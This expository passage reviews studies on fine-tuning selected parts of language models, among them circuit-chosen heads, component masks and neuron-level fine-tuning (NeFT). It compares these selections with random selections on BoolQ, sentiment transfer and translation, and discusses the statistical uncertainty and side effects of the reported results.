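Seth and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ. They trained the top 30 per cent of components on 500 questions for three epochs (passes through the data) and tested the model on 300 other questions. The same recipe with a random mask and with no mask gave the comparison figures:

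| Selector | Chosen mask, accuracy | Chosen mask, perplexity | Random mask, accuracy | Random mask, perplexity | Full training, accuracy | Full training, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 0.697 | 12.1 | 0.667 | 11.7 | 0.677 | 14.2 |
| Taylor | 0.690 | 11.6 | 0.663 | 13.9 | 0.663 | 20.6 |
| EAP-IG | 0.670 | 12.0 | 0.663 | 13.9 | 0.663 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 0.653 | 14.1 | 0.657 | 13.8 | 0.683 | 22.0 |

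IBCircuit's lead of 3.0 points over the random mask is only nine questions, 209 correct answers against 200. The standard error of one accuracy near 0.67 is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 300) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. For the difference between two independent tests, it would be about 3.8 points. Both models answered the same 300 questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If they disagreed on 60 questions, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, still nearly as large as the lead itself.

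Results also varied between runs of the same method. Full training doesn't depend on the selector, yet its accuracy ranged from 0.663 to 0.683 and its perplexity from 14.2 to 22.0 across groups of runs. Seth and colleagues report the same data, settings and seed for all runs, so accuracy can differ by two points without any change in method.

Over 16 combinations of selector and model, the mean difference between the chosen and random masks was −0.001, or a tenth of a point. The standard error of this mean would be about one point if the comparisons were independent, but they share test questions and random-mask runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. This is evidence against an average benefit of several points, but a benefit of one point could have gone unnoticed. The average also includes selectors that do not come from circuit discovery, such as Taylor.

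The masks protected the model's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 11.05 before training, 11.6 to 14.1 after training with any mask, and 14.2 to 22.0 after full training. Random masks also gave this protection, so Seth and colleagues attribute it to training fewer weights. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps might also have protected the model during full training, but they did not test this.

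BoolQ accuracy before training was only 0.413, although the same model scored 0.755 before pruning in the earlier trial, under a different evaluation procedure. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning the expected answer format. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.62, which leaves little room for one mask to outperform another.

The trial appears from its description to have used component-level scores, so it does not show whether choosing single neurons would beat a random choice. As in the pruning trial, two selections with the same number of components can contain very different numbers of weights.

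### Training the heads that a task depends on

One possible explanation for the BoolQ result is that the selected components weren't especially important for the task. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) checked that their circuit mattered before training it.

They adapted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from judging sentiment in Indonesian texts to judging it in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau texts, with 25 to 100 training examples per language. They used contextual decomposition to find the circuit on Indonesian texts. Ordinary texts have no obvious corrupt version, so they compared each head's activation with its average over a set containing equal numbers of texts with each label. They scored each head by how strongly its contribution favoured the right label. The circuit contained about 63 of the model's 512 heads.

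Replacing the activations of these heads with averages reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random heads outside the circuit. The researchers then trained only the circuit heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4 per cent of the parameters. The query and output weights of 63 heads make up about 1.3 per cent of the parameters, so the mask probably also allows training of key and value weights, which each head shares with three others. If so, training the circuit could change some heads outside it.

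The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four seeds and all training sizes. The emotion and topic tasks test whether sentiment training harms other abilities.

| Part trained | New languages | Indonesian | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
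| Heads favouring the wrong label | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| All parameters | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The random heads were far less important to the original task, but training them worked almost as well as training the circuit heads. The difference on the new languages was 0.8 points, but in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both sets scored 58.7 per cent. An ordinary random mask would include some circuit heads, so it might have come even closer. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can recruit other heads for a task instead of changing the existing mechanism.

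The circuit did better than random heads on emotion, by 4.1 points in the smaller model and 3.3 in the larger. On topics, it led by 5.0 points in the smaller model but trailed by 1.8 in the larger. The researchers describe the circuit as the most balanced choice, but only its advantage on emotion appeared in both models.

They also count LoRA's topic score of 48.5 per cent as weak retention, but the original model scored 51.3. Fine-tuning the circuit raised the score to 69.3, perhaps because sentiment training taught the model to answer classification questions in the right form. That improvement is useful, but it does not measure how well the model kept what it knew.

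Full training severely damaged the model. Its scores of 6.1 per cent on emotion and 12.2 on topics suggest that it often stopped giving valid answers to those tasks, and its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia rose from 14 to 136. Perplexity stayed at 14 with circuit-only training or LoRA. But the researchers used the same learning rate for every method instead of tuning it for each, so full training at a lower rate might have done less harm.

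In another test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuning heads outside the circuit gave slightly better results on average than fine-tuning heads inside it, with 64.5 per cent against 63.5 on the new languages and 73.3 against 72.0 on English.

### Neuron-level fine-tuning

Neuron-level fine-tuning (NeFT) selects much smaller units. In *Let's Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) first fine-tune the whole model, then compare each unit's weights before and after. They select the units with the lowest cosine similarity and train only those units in the original model, using a gradient mask.

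NeFT defines a neuron as a row of a weight matrix in an MLP sublayer. Its parameter counts imply 4,096 weights per row in Llama-2-7b-chat, the size of the vector through which one hidden neuron reads from or writes to the residual stream. NeFT can therefore train a hidden neuron's reading weights while freezing its writing weights. Because NeFT measures change by cosine similarity, it ignores changes in a row's length. If training doubles every weight in a row, the similarity is still 1, and NeFT treats the row as unchanged.

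The main tests were translation tasks, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. With 20,000 English–Chinese training examples, full training scored 22.2, LoRA 27.2 and NeFT 28.7, with LoRA and NeFT each training about 9 per cent of the parameters. With 100,000 examples, the scores were 26.4, 26.2 and 30.5. NeFT's lead almost vanished when both methods trained few parameters. On the smaller dataset, NeFT scored 27.2 with 25.6 million trainable parameters, while LoRA scored 27.1 with 20 million.

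Most of NeFT's advantage over full training on the smaller dataset could come from limiting the number of trainable weights, since LoRA beat full training by 4.9 points without selecting any neurons. Training randomly chosen neurons would show how much the selection adds, but Xu and colleagues report no such test. They started with the most-changed neurons, covering 3 per cent of the model's parameters, then added either more of the most-changed neurons or some of the least-changed ones. Adding the least-changed neurons gave worse results, so the two ends of the ranking differ. But a random set would include neurons from the whole ranking and might do nearly as well as the top-ranked ones.

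Xu and colleagues conclude that an approximate selection of units is good enough. Choosing units after only 800 steps of full training gave 28.5 BLEU, compared with 28.7 after training to convergence. Units chosen on one dataset also worked equally well on another from the same field, although choosing on the second dataset would have changed about a third of them.

Training on English–Chinese pairs left Hindi–Chinese translation very poor, and training more parameters usually made it worse. NeFT scored 2.4 BLEU with 0.4 per cent of the parameters trained and 0.5 BLEU with 9 per cent. LoRA's score fell from 2.9 at rank 8 to 0.1 at rank 256. The main experiments covered only translation and summarisation, so they provide little evidence about general side effects.

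### Where the studies disagree

| Study | What the selection controls | Trainable share of parameters | Chosen units compared with random ones | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Extra LoRA rank in five layers | 0.7% | +4.0 points on mathematics | None |
| Seth and colleagues | Which components train | 30% of components; share of weights unclear | −0.1 points on average | Perplexity |
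| Nur'aini and colleagues | Which heads train | 2.4% | +0.8 points in the 1B model, none in the 3B model | Original language, emotion, topics, perplexity |
| Xu and colleagues | Which MLP weight vectors train | 0.4 to 12% | Not tested | Other language pairs |

The unlearning experiment by Sadhu and colleagues also favoured attribution over a random choice, but with only one random set.

The positive result on mathematics may differ from the others because CircuitLoRA bases its selection on where an earlier training run changed the circuit, whereas the masks on BoolQ and sentiment use scores from the model before such training. Those scores can miss units that matter little to the model's current answer but would be useful to train.

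Training can improve the answer by changing a unit whose attribution score is zero. The unit in the pruning example scores zero because attribution depends on the difference between two prompts, and this unit always outputs 5. But training depends on the gradient of each weight. The gradient at the unit's output is 0.4, so if the unit is linear, an incoming weight that receives an input of 2 has a gradient of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and training can change it.

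The budget, meaning the share of the model that is trained, may also matter. A model can probably learn BoolQ in many ways using 30 per cent of its components, so most masks of that size could work. A good choice should matter more when very few weights can change, but circuit heads and random heads nearly tied with only 2.4 per cent of the parameters. Selecting single neurons would allow much smaller budgets, and neuron circuits overlap less between tasks than component-level circuits do, which could reduce side effects. None of these four studies compared training neurons chosen by circuit scores with training a random set of the same size.
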